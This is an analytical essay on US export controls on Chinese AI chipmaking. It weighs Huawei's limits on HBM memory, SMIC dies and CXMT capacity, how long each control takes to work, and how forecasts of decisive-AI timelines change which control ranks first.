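Suppose Huawei has 2 million good dies and 4.8 million memory stacks, and each chip takes two dies and eight stacks. It has enough dies for 1 million chips, but memory limits it to 600,000. Ten percent more stacks would let it make 60,000 more chips, but the same increase in dies would add none. If an export control cut Huawei's supply of dies by a third, it could still make 600,000 chips.

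Some chips also fail during packaging, which wastes both inputs. If 80 percent survived, Huawei would have 480,000 working chips. Raising the survival rate to 90 percent would add 60,000, regardless of which input was scarce.

Designers can also change the numbers in the formula. Huawei lists two versions of the 950DT, with 96 and 144 gigabytes of memory but the same bandwidth. A given supply of memory is enough for 50 percent more chips of the 96-gigabyte version. However, the types of memory are not interchangeable. Most of Huawei's stockpile is 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, which suit the 910C but not the 950DT, so Huawei can run out of memory for one chip while it still has memory for another.

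### What Huawei stockpiled

Before the controls tightened, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of US rules. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, by SemiAnalysis's count. A teardown of a Huawei 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Much of Huawei's recent "domestic" production was therefore assembled from foreign parts.

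SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was already limiting Huawei's production of Ascend chips. It estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 that year, but could have made 1,175,000 with enough memory for every die. It expected the stock of foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year.

Epoch AI later reached a somewhat different estimate, assuming that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. The Ascends Huawei made from late 2024 to the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after further losses.

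If Huawei did end 2025 with millions of unused memory stacks, memory did not strictly limit production that year. Dies or packaging may have been the limit, or Huawei may have been saving memory because it knew how little was coming. The evidence for a memory bottleneck is therefore stronger for 2026, when Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out, than for 2025.

### Whether SMIC can make enough dies

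Huawei now depends on SMIC for most of its new dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for only about 80 dies as large as the 910C's, so 20,000 wafers would yield about 1.6 million dies even if every die worked. SemiAnalysis's figure of "millions" of Ascend dies a month from at most 20,000 wafers is therefore too high.

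The conclusion holds under a more cautious calculation. If only 30 percent of the dies worked, as McGuire assumed, 20,000 wafers a month would provide 5.8 million good dies a year, enough for 2.9 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Those wafers would take only a third of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it used all its advanced capacity for them and memory were not a constraint.

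Huawei has also made its dies smaller. Each 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and each 950 has two of about 400. If 30 percent of the larger dies work, then about 48 percent of the smaller ones would work at the same defect rate. A wafer would hold about 140 of the smaller dies, so the number of good dies per wafer would rise from 24 to almost 70. Each 950 is only about two-thirds as powerful as a 910C, so Huawei would get nearly twice as much compute from a wafer. The gain could be smaller because the 950 uses a newer process that may have more defects.

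Dies may not be plentiful. SMIC's advanced lines also make Huawei's phone processors and AI chips for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, which was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware thought SMIC would have to take capacity from other important customers to give Cambricon more. SMIC's production is also slow. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to packaged chip, compared with three at TSMC for a similar process. Spare capacity at SMIC today would therefore not produce finished chips until well into next year.

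Even so, SMIC would have to be doing far worse than these estimates suggest for dies to be as scarce as HBM. If only one in ten of the smaller dies worked, making the 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would take about a quarter of SMIC's advanced capacity.

### CXMT's progress

Chinese memory makers came late to HBM, mainly because they had not invested in it. Just after the December 2024 rule, the analyst Ray Wang estimated in *Export Controls and HBM* that CXMT was six to eight years behind the leaders. CXMT had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2, which Samsung had been making since 2016. Wang expected CXMT to need another six to eight years to match the best HBM then on sale, and possibly longer because of the new equipment controls.

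CXMT has moved faster than that. By August 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met its specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and it will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, because Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

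Low yields leave a lot of room for growth. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If its yield also doubled over those two years, its output would rise nearly sevenfold. CXMT has the factory space, since it already supplies a tenth of the world's DRAM by revenue, but it may not have enough equipment. It bought years' worth of tools in 2024, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate that these will last through 2026 or 2027, after which CXMT would have trouble expanding.

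### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. This matches what Huawei itself reportedly expects to ship. The last column converts Epoch AI's numbers at 0.76 H100-equivalents for a 910C and about 0.5 for either kind of 950:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
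| 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile and smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh of the compute. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips and called the result highly speculative.

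Other estimates for 2026 differ greatly, largely because they count different things. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and warned that Huawei's output would fall sharply without foreign memory. Its forecast for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's. The estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI also counts the leftover stockpile and 750,000 chips that use no HBM.

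AI Frontiers was more optimistic about Chinese memory, estimating in February that China could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026. That would be enough for 600,000 AI chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent packaging yield. The arithmetic works only if "dies" means finished stacks, which would make the estimate three and a half times SemiAnalysis's. CXMT's yields in October make the lower figure more believable. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. The 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates would contain about 3 million dies, so Huawei either obtained many more dies than it had planned for or is making fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

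Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei loses the 910C's 330,000 H100-equivalents. To replace them with 950DTs, it would need nearly four times as much Chinese HBM as in 2026. If CXMT starts as many wafers as SemiAnalysis forecasts, and each takes about five months to become finished chips, the supply of Chinese HBM for 2027 would be about three and a half times as large as for 2026. Huawei's output could therefore stay roughly flat in 2027 unless it smuggles more memory, gets better yields or makes more 950PRs.

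### What prices and shortages show

The price of smuggled memory is the most direct evidence of a shortage. Stan reported that, according to a broker in Shenzhen, the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the chip's current price.

Chinese companies pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay for HBM, and that difference is hard to explain without the American controls. The controls did not cause the whole price increase, though, because HBM is scarce everywhere.

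Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run mostly on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. This suggests that Huawei doesn't have enough HBM of its own. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both Korean companies say they comply with export rules.

Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese AI chipmakers have also raised prices sharply, which Reuters attributed to the cost of HBM in *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Its 910C had sold out by August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026).

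Between January and September, the price of Huawei's 950PR rose from around 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, while that of the 910C rose from around 90,000 to more than 110,000. The 950PR's price rose by a larger percentage, although the chip apparently contains no HBM. Buyers may have turned to it because they could not get anything better, or ordinary memory may have become more expensive. But if Huawei had plenty of dies and cheap memory for the 950PR, it should have been able to make more of them at these prices. Something besides HBM, perhaps SMIC's long production cycle or packaging, may be limiting 950PR production.

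Huawei's public comments don't show whether production capacity or HBM is the limiting input. In September Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said that capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to *中國輝達？* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網. Huawei also cut the largest planned system of Ascend 960s from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Analysts blamed shortages of both production capacity and HBM, but Huawei might have scaled the system back anyway because connecting 15,488 chips is so hard. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, noted that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened, but a shortage of either input could explain that too.

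### Design software

Design software isn't in the formula because making chips doesn't use it up. Once Huawei's engineers finish a design, SMIC can manufacture it millions of times. Losing the software would delay or weaken Huawei's next chip but wouldn't affect production of its current ones.

Even this effect seems limited. Huawei has designed several generations of Ascend chips since the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019. It can use Chinese design software, including its own, or pirate American tools.

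The 2025 software restrictions mostly affected other Chinese designers. BIS imposed them in late May and lifted them in early July, too soon to affect chip production, since an AI chip takes years to develop. A longer ban might have hurt companies such as Alibaba, which designs its own AI chips and had not already been cut off from American software. But while memory is scarce, losing Alibaba's designs would not necessarily reduce the total number of chips, because Huawei or Cambricon could use the memory instead.

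The episode is better evidence of the software's bargaining value. Beijing probably wanted the software back when it agreed to resume licensing magnets, although Washington may simply have needed the magnets badly. Later that summer, Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its HBM controls, but not for access to TSMC or lithography tools, according to SemiAnalysis. This supports the view that memory was China's most pressing shortage, but it does not show that memory mattered more to Beijing than design software, because China already had the software back.

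Design software could become more important around 2030, when Huawei plans to build Ascend chips with two or more layers of processor circuits. Epoch AI lists this software among the things Huawei must still improve for its later, denser versions to work. A ban now might slow that effort, but it would also give Chinese software companies several years to replace the American tools before Huawei needed them most.

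### Which control would remove the most output

Of the existing controls, the HBM ban probably limits Chinese production the most at present. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Lifting the ban would raise production by less than these figures suggest, because 5 million 910Cs need 40 million stacks of HBM, three times what China stockpiled, and HBM is scarce worldwide. But even a fraction of 5 million chips would be a large increase.

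Stopping the smuggling of HBM would remove more chips in the near term than any other new measure. This would involve applying the export controls on memory to HBM attached to a useless processor, and investigating the companies that package it. By Epoch AI's figures, this would have prevented only 80,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei is making in 2026, or about 5 percent of its compute. The alternatives would have removed even less, because SMIC seems to have spare dies for the chips that need HBM, CXMT already has most of the tools for its current expansion, and a ban on design software would not stop any chip now in production. Smuggled memory will also matter more in 2027, when the stockpile has run out and the 960DT goes on sale.

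Restricting CXMT's equipment would withhold more over the following years. The most useful measures would restrict the tools CXMT still has to buy to reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month, especially the Japanese etching tools that American rules don't cover. A ban on CXMT alone would be easy to get around, because other Chinese companies can stack and package the memory.

As CXMT expands, memory will gradually stop being the limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity of 5 million 910Cs would provide enough dies for about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei should still have dies to spare. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would take three to five times SMIC's 2026 capacity if Huawei got no more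 compute from each wafer, so dies would probably become the scarcer input between 2028 and 2030. Stacking two layers of processor circuits would make this happen sooner, because each chip would need more dies.

After that, stopping a smuggled stack of HBM would no longer reduce output much, and controls on SMIC's machines, parts and servicing would reduce it more. Some equipment controls would work in either case, because CXMT and SMIC both use immersion DUV machines and advanced etching and deposition tools. Withholding these would limit memory production now and die production later. People who rank equipment first therefore don't need to predict exactly when the bottleneck will move, as long as the allies restrict sales to memory makers as strictly as sales to SMIC.

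## How soon each control takes effect

Controls on SMIC's machines will probably become the tighter limit on Huawei's output between 2028 and 2030, once memory is no longer the scarcest input. These controls are of little use to someone who expects AI to become decisive in 2028, meaning that the country with the best AI, or the most of it, gains an advantage its rival can't soon undo. Someone who expects this to happen in 2036 may think no control matters more. How much this date affects a ranking depends on how long each control takes to work.

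### From a new rule to a weaker AI system

A ban on AI chips works fairly quickly. A company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them, so the ban would start to affect new Chinese models after one to two and a half years. The effect on how many users a company can serve would come sooner, because chips can run existing models as soon as they are installed.

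A ban on chipmaking machines has to reduce a fab's output before any of this can happen. The EUV denial is the best guide to how long that takes. The Dutch government stopped the shipments in 2019, and by 2023 SMIC was visibly stuck near 7 nm. A new ban might reduce chip production after two to four years and affect AI systems one to two years later. If it began in January 2027, it would first affect Chinese developers between 2030 and 2033.

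| Control | Rough time until it affects Chinese AI | What causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Months | Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence |
| AI chips | Under a year for serving users, 1 to 2.5 years for new models | Installation, then training |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1 to 3 years | Packaging and installation, plus any stockpile |
| Servicing of machines | 2 to 3 years if fabs fail quickly, much longer if they improvise | Wear on the machines, then SMIC's slow production |
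| Design software | 3 to 5 years | Fabs keep making chips that engineers have already designed |
| New bans on machine sales | 3 to 6 years | Fabs keep running the machines they have |

These rough estimates are for a control that works as intended from the first day. Few controls have done so. Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips delayed much of the effect of the October 2022 rules by a year. Samsung's shipments in December 2024 helped Huawei keep using foreign memory into 2026.

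### An illustrative crossover

A simple model shows how much the lags matter:

total effect = compute withheld per year × (years until decisive AI − lag)

If decisive AI arrives before the lag is over, the effect is zero. Take a chip ban that withholds 1 unit of compute a year after a one-year lag, and a new equipment ban that withholds 3 units a year after a four-year lag. All of these numbers are invented. If T is the number of years until decisive AI, the two bans have the same total effect when

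T − 1 = 3 × (T − 4)

which gives T = 5.5 years. With an equipment lag of three years, they are equal at 4 years.

| Years until decisive AI | Chip ban | Equipment ban, four-year lag | Equipment ban, three-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 21 |

For bans that start in January 2027, the crossover comes in mid-2032 with the longer lag and in January 2031 with the shorter one.

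In this example, making the equipment ban take effect sooner helps more than making it stronger. Cutting its lag by a year brings the crossover a year and a half earlier. Raising its effect from 3 units a year to 4 brings the crossover only six months earlier, and no increase in strength could bring it below four years.

Each ban stops adding to its total once Chinese products fully replace what it withholds. If Chinese tools fully replace the missing foreign ones by year 8, the equipment ban's total stops at 12 units, and the chip ban catches up in year 13. If they do so by year 5, the equipment ban's total stops at 3 units. The chip ban has already withheld 4 units by then, so the equipment ban never takes the lead.

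Chinese tools also take time to have an effect, because a fab has to install them, tune them and make chips with them. A ban might therefore keep withholding compute for about four years after adequate Chinese machines become available. UBS forecasts volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines between 2028 and 2031, which would put the end of the effect between 2032 and 2035, or roughly years 5 to 8 of a ban that starts in January 2027. That range is too wide to show whether a new DUV ban would ever overtake the chip ban. The later date looks more likely for AI chips, since the first Chinese machines may be good enough only for older chips.

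Substitution weakens the chip ban too, once Huawei can make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's. If the ban's yearly effect shrank by a tenth of a unit each year, the crossover would come at about 5.1 years instead of 5.5. The change is small because much of the ban's effect comes before it has weakened much.

### The argument that neither control matters

Some sceptics think neither kind of control will work, whenever decisive AI arrives. If it is close, they argue, it is too late to change where the chips will be. If it is far off, the countries that gain most will be those that make the best use of AI, whoever makes the chips. They add that chips will tend to go to whoever can use them most profitably, and that a ban only raises the price.

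This argument leaves out the years in between. If decisive AI is four years away, a chip ban has three years to work. The argument also treats computing power as a commodity that anyone can rent. Large AI developers usually want their own clusters or exclusive use of someone else's, and the US government can restrict rentals, as it did in November 2026. A country short of computing power also has less of it for using AI across its economy, so AI adoption is hard to separate from ownership of computing power.

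The sceptics have a better case against new equipment controls, because these would only begin to have an effect around 2031, too late for anyone who expects decisive AI in 2029.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also argues that the value of the controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, chip controls could stop China from deploying it at scale. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient in chips, and the controls will have cost American companies revenue and hastened China's independence from Taiwan. This second possibility is a stronger objection to controls on chips than to controls on chipmaking machines, because China's progress toward self-sufficiency depends partly on which machines it can buy. Low and colleagues did not expect China to use its own EUV machines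 commercially until at least 2037.

### Existing controls and new ones

China has fewer and worse AI chips today because of the 2019 decision to deny it EUV machines. If advanced AI arrives soon, that decision will still have mattered, but a new DUV ban could take effect too late to have any value.

Lifting the EUV denial would also take effect slowly. If ASML began shipping EUV machines to SMIC tomorrow, SMIC would have to install them and develop a new process, and Chinese AI companies would probably see few extra chips before 2030. By contrast, H200s could be running within months of arriving, and Huawei could soon use foreign memory to finish more Ascends because SMIC seems to have spare dies. Someone who expects decisive AI in 2028 should therefore worry more about Washington lifting the chip and memory bans than about it lifting the EUV denial. The EUV denial would still be worth keeping,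 because it has few downsides and the forecast may be wrong.

A ban on servicing may be the fastest way to restrict equipment. Patel and colleagues thought losing tools and service could badly handicap existing fabs within six months. By JP Morgan's estimate, SMIC takes another eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, and installation takes about four more. The loss would then reach data centres after 18 months, and new models after two to three years.

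That is probably the fastest a servicing ban could work. While memory is scarcer than dies, SMIC could lose some die production without reducing Ascend output, so the ban would have to cut die production severely or reach the memory makers too. If Khan was right that machines can run for years without support, a servicing ban would take nearly as long to work as a sales ban.

### When decisive AI might arrive

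The evidence for an early date became much stronger in November 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

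Five days later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their several methods gave results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

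Those methods are less independent than they look, because METR's report was the biggest influence on the new forecasts. The forecasts have also changed quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This group's forecasts have shifted by more than a year in less time than a new equipment ban would take to have any effect on chip production.

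METR's tests of public models also show fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. In METR's original results, the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has since added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

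Part of the older trend may come from how METR measured difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early gains less impressive but gives little reason to doubt recent ones, because the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

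*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) makes a better case for slower progress than Brookings, which assumed that AI had already stalled. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI models can handle with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as what OpenAI found in practice and 41 times as long as what Google found. Real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer, and Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and practice is growing.

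METR's Anthropic study partly avoids Naam's objection because it also looked inside a company. But the acceleration it reported was in scores on a capability index, and the public can't check the evidence for what caused it. Critics have suggested to Naam that Anthropic may be further ahead than OpenAI and Google. If so, a date soon after 2027 remains plausible for Anthropic, though the wider economy could still take years longer.

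The evidence suggests that decisive AI will more likely than not arrive before 2031, with a serious possibility that it arrives before 2029. In the crossover model, those dates favour chip controls over new equipment controls. If decisive AI arrives in 2027, even a new chip ban would come too late to affect much training. Only measures already in force would matter, along with any that take effect within months, such as limits on rented compute and better enforcement against smuggling.

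Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Theft would make chip controls less useful for keeping China's models worse than American ones. But China would still need chips to run a stolen model, so the controls would become more important for limiting how many copies it could run.

### Compute when AI does the research

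The crossover model treats every unit of compute as equally valuable. That may be wrong if AI is doing research, because compute withheld early could slow every later advance.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments are about equally important:

research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

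Cotra estimates that a company would have to discover better methods two to three times as fast to double overall progress. With the same compute for experiments, that would take four to nine times as much labour. Today it may take closer to ten times as much, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much a shortage of compute would slow a Chinese lab. If both sides have equally good human researchers, a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute works about 1.9 times as fast, which is Parrack's result. If AI does the research, labour also depends on compute, so the American lab has 3.5 times as much of both inputs and works 3.5 times as fast. The formula is crude, and a Chinese lab could copy some of the American lab's results, but chip controls could still become considerably more important as labs automate their research.

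Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about how far the speedup will go. A shortage of compute has not stopped Anthropic's pace from roughly doubling, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. But Davidson thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later, and that some new methods may work only in larger training runs. If so, withholding chips would matter most just as AI research was accelerating. This is a reason to rank chips above equipment on a short forecast by a wider margin than the table of totals suggests.

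However, compute may keep its value after the decisive date, because a country can use extra chips to run more copies of its models. The crossover model ends when decisive AI arrives, so it omits the compute an equipment ban would withhold after that. Someone who expects a long competition in deployment should use a later end date, even if they expect superhuman AI next year.

### Eight possible futures

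Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, tried to plan for several futures at once. Their essay appeared in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 and later in full as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers produce eight combinations:

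| AI progress | Copying | Is China racing? | Advice that bears on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Tighten every layer as far as enforcement allows |
| Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect compute, models and talent |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Chip controls buy time, unless China has its own supply of compute |
| Superintelligence | Easy | No | None specific; perhaps use the lead to block others |
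| Levels off | Hard | Yes | Controls remain valuable, but should not hinder sales of American AI elsewhere |
| Levels off | Hard | No | Share access with partners, but keep critical elements at home |
| Levels off | Easy | Yes | Less benefit, and possible harm in extreme cases |
| Levels off | Easy | No | None specific; spread American systems |

Sullivan and Feldman do not rank chips against equipment in any of these futures. They also consider whether superintelligence will arrive but not when, although Brookings took their framework to be about whether it is imminent. Suppose superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it. A new equipment ban would accomplish nothing in time if superintelligence is two years away, but it might be the most effective measure available if superintelligence is ten years away.

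No control clearly ranks high in all eight futures. Chip controls rank high where copying is hard and China is racing. They lose much of their value if China can make its own chips or get good results with few of them, and may then even hinder the spread of American technology. New equipment controls would help keep China from building its own chip supply, but only if there is enough time for them to take effect.

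The EUV denial comes closest to passing the test, mainly because the United States gives up little by keeping it. The denial makes a Chinese supply of good chips less likely, and the United States can spread its AI systems abroad without selling China lithography machines. In futures where compute matters less, the denial achieves less, but ending it would still gain the United States little. This supports keeping it in every future, though it would not always be the most important control.

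Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing a most likely future and then hedging against the worst ones. In the crossover model, hedging can favour a slow control. Suppose an official thinks decisive AI will arrive in either three years or ten, and the equipment ban has a four-year lag. The chip ban withholds 2 units if AI arrives in three years and 9 if it arrives in ten, while the equipment ban withholds none in the first case and 18 in the second. The chip ban has the larger expected effect only if the official is more than 82 percent sure of the three-year date.

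That threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If Chinese tools make the equipment ban ineffective in year 8, the threshold falls to 60 percent. If compute withheld in the three-year case is also worth three times as much, because AI is speeding up research, it falls to 33 percent. An official who finds these assumptions reasonable and largely accepts the AI Futures Project's dates would rank chip controls first.

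The official would also have to consider how long each decision can wait. A chip ban adopted in 2029 could still limit Chinese AI in 2031, but an equipment ban adopted in 2029 probably could not do so before 2032, and China could keep buying machines until then. If there is a good chance that decisive AI is ten years away, the US should therefore restrict equipment well before anyone can be sure when it will arrive.

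## How the rankings have shaped US decisions

The Trump administration has officially recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment since it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. For AI chips, the plan mainly recommends better enforcement, including checking the chips' locations and having intelligence officials help find diverted ones. For equipment, it recommends new controls, because the United States and its allies restrict the main machines but leave many of their subsystems unrestricted. If allies sell China what American companies may not, the plan recommends using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs to get them to adopt matching controls.

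The administration has been slow to act on the equipment advice. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article about a bill introduced in April 2026, said the government had not substantively updated its chip or equipment controls since December 2024. The next major rule, in November 2026, dealt with rented chips. Officials who ranked equipment first, such as Sacks, defended the controls they inherited but added little to them.

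### What Washington kept and what it traded

The talks with China give a rough test of which controls officials valued. Officials should have kept a control they ranked highly even when Beijing would have made concessions to have it removed.

| Control | What Washington did | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Kept the denial throughout | Its high rank, and little to gain by ending it |
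| High-bandwidth memory | Kept the ban after Chinese negotiators asked for relief in 2025 | Probably its rank |
| Blackwell chips | Kept the presumption of denial | Rank by performance |
| H20 and H200 chips | Restricted the H20 in April 2025, licensed it from July, then opened the way for the H200 | Trade talks and Nvidia's case for selling |
| Design software | Restricted it in May 2025 and released it in July | Magnets |
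| Affiliates of listed companies | Restricted them in September 2025 and suspended the rule in November | Rare earths |
| Remote access | Restricted it in November 2026 | An old gap in the rules, with the Nvidia scandal deciding the timing |

The affiliates rule is the clearest case of a trade. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule should have pleased both people who rank equipment first and people who rank enforcement first, since unlisted affiliates are an obvious way for a restricted chipmaker to buy tools.

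The rule on affiliates lasted six weeks before the US suspended it for a year, when China paused its wider rare-earth controls. Affiliates were just as useful to Chinese chipmakers in November as in September, so the threat to magnet supplies explains the suspension far better than any ranking does.

Washington had given up its restrictions on design software in much the same way. The harder a product is for China to replace, the more Beijing should be willing to concede in return for relief. An administration looking for something to trade may therefore offer first to ease the controls that analysts would call chokepoints.

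This did not happen to EUV machines, and their rank is only part of the reason. ASML needs a Dutch licence to ship them, so Washington could not have allowed the sales on its own. The machines would also do little for Chinese AI companies before 2030, which makes them less useful in a negotiation over this year's supply of magnets.

The memory ban is better evidence that Washington kept to a ranking under pressure. Chinese negotiators asked for relief from the ban in the summer of 2025, when Washington was already relaxing controls on the H20 and design software, and they did not get it. Their offer in return is unknown and may have been too small. But the refusal is consistent with the view that memory was the input Huawei most needed.

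The administration's decision to let Nvidia sell China the older H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips also reflects a ranking, though only among chips. Revenue for the Treasury is a weak explanation for allowing the H200 sales. A 25 percent fee on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold China in the quarter to October 2026 would come to about $600 million, which is trivial in the federal budget. Nvidia's argument about keeping Chinese developers on American technology and the wish for a calmer trade relationship probably mattered more.

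Democrats attacked these trades when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Senate Minority Leader Charles Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the administration ran the "most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and that Biden had let critical technologies flow abroad. Schumer's charge fits the affiliates rule and the design software, but not EUV or memory, where the administration kept its existing controls.

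### A failed bill and three new ones

In 2025, Congress tried to set its own priority through the GAIN AI Act, led by Republican Senator Jim Banks, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, to remove the measure from that year's defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

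The bill did not become law, but BIS applied the same idea when it opened the way for H200 sales a few weeks later. It required exporters to show that American customers would not have to wait longer for their orders. But BIS can drop this licence condition much more easily than Congress could have repealed the law.

Three bills in the 2026 defence package each put a different control first:

| Bill | Ranking it embodies | Leading supporters | Opponents |
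|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | AI chips first | Banks; Senator Elizabeth Warren | US industry groups; Beijing |
| Chip Security Act | Enforcement first | Republican Senator Tom Cotton; Warren | US industry groups; Beijing |
| MATCH Act | Equipment first, including parts and servicing | Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Schumer; Warren | The Dutch government; the European Commission; US industry groups; Beijing |

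The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The defence bill would require the Commerce Department to restrict remote access to AI chips, which the department began to do in November.

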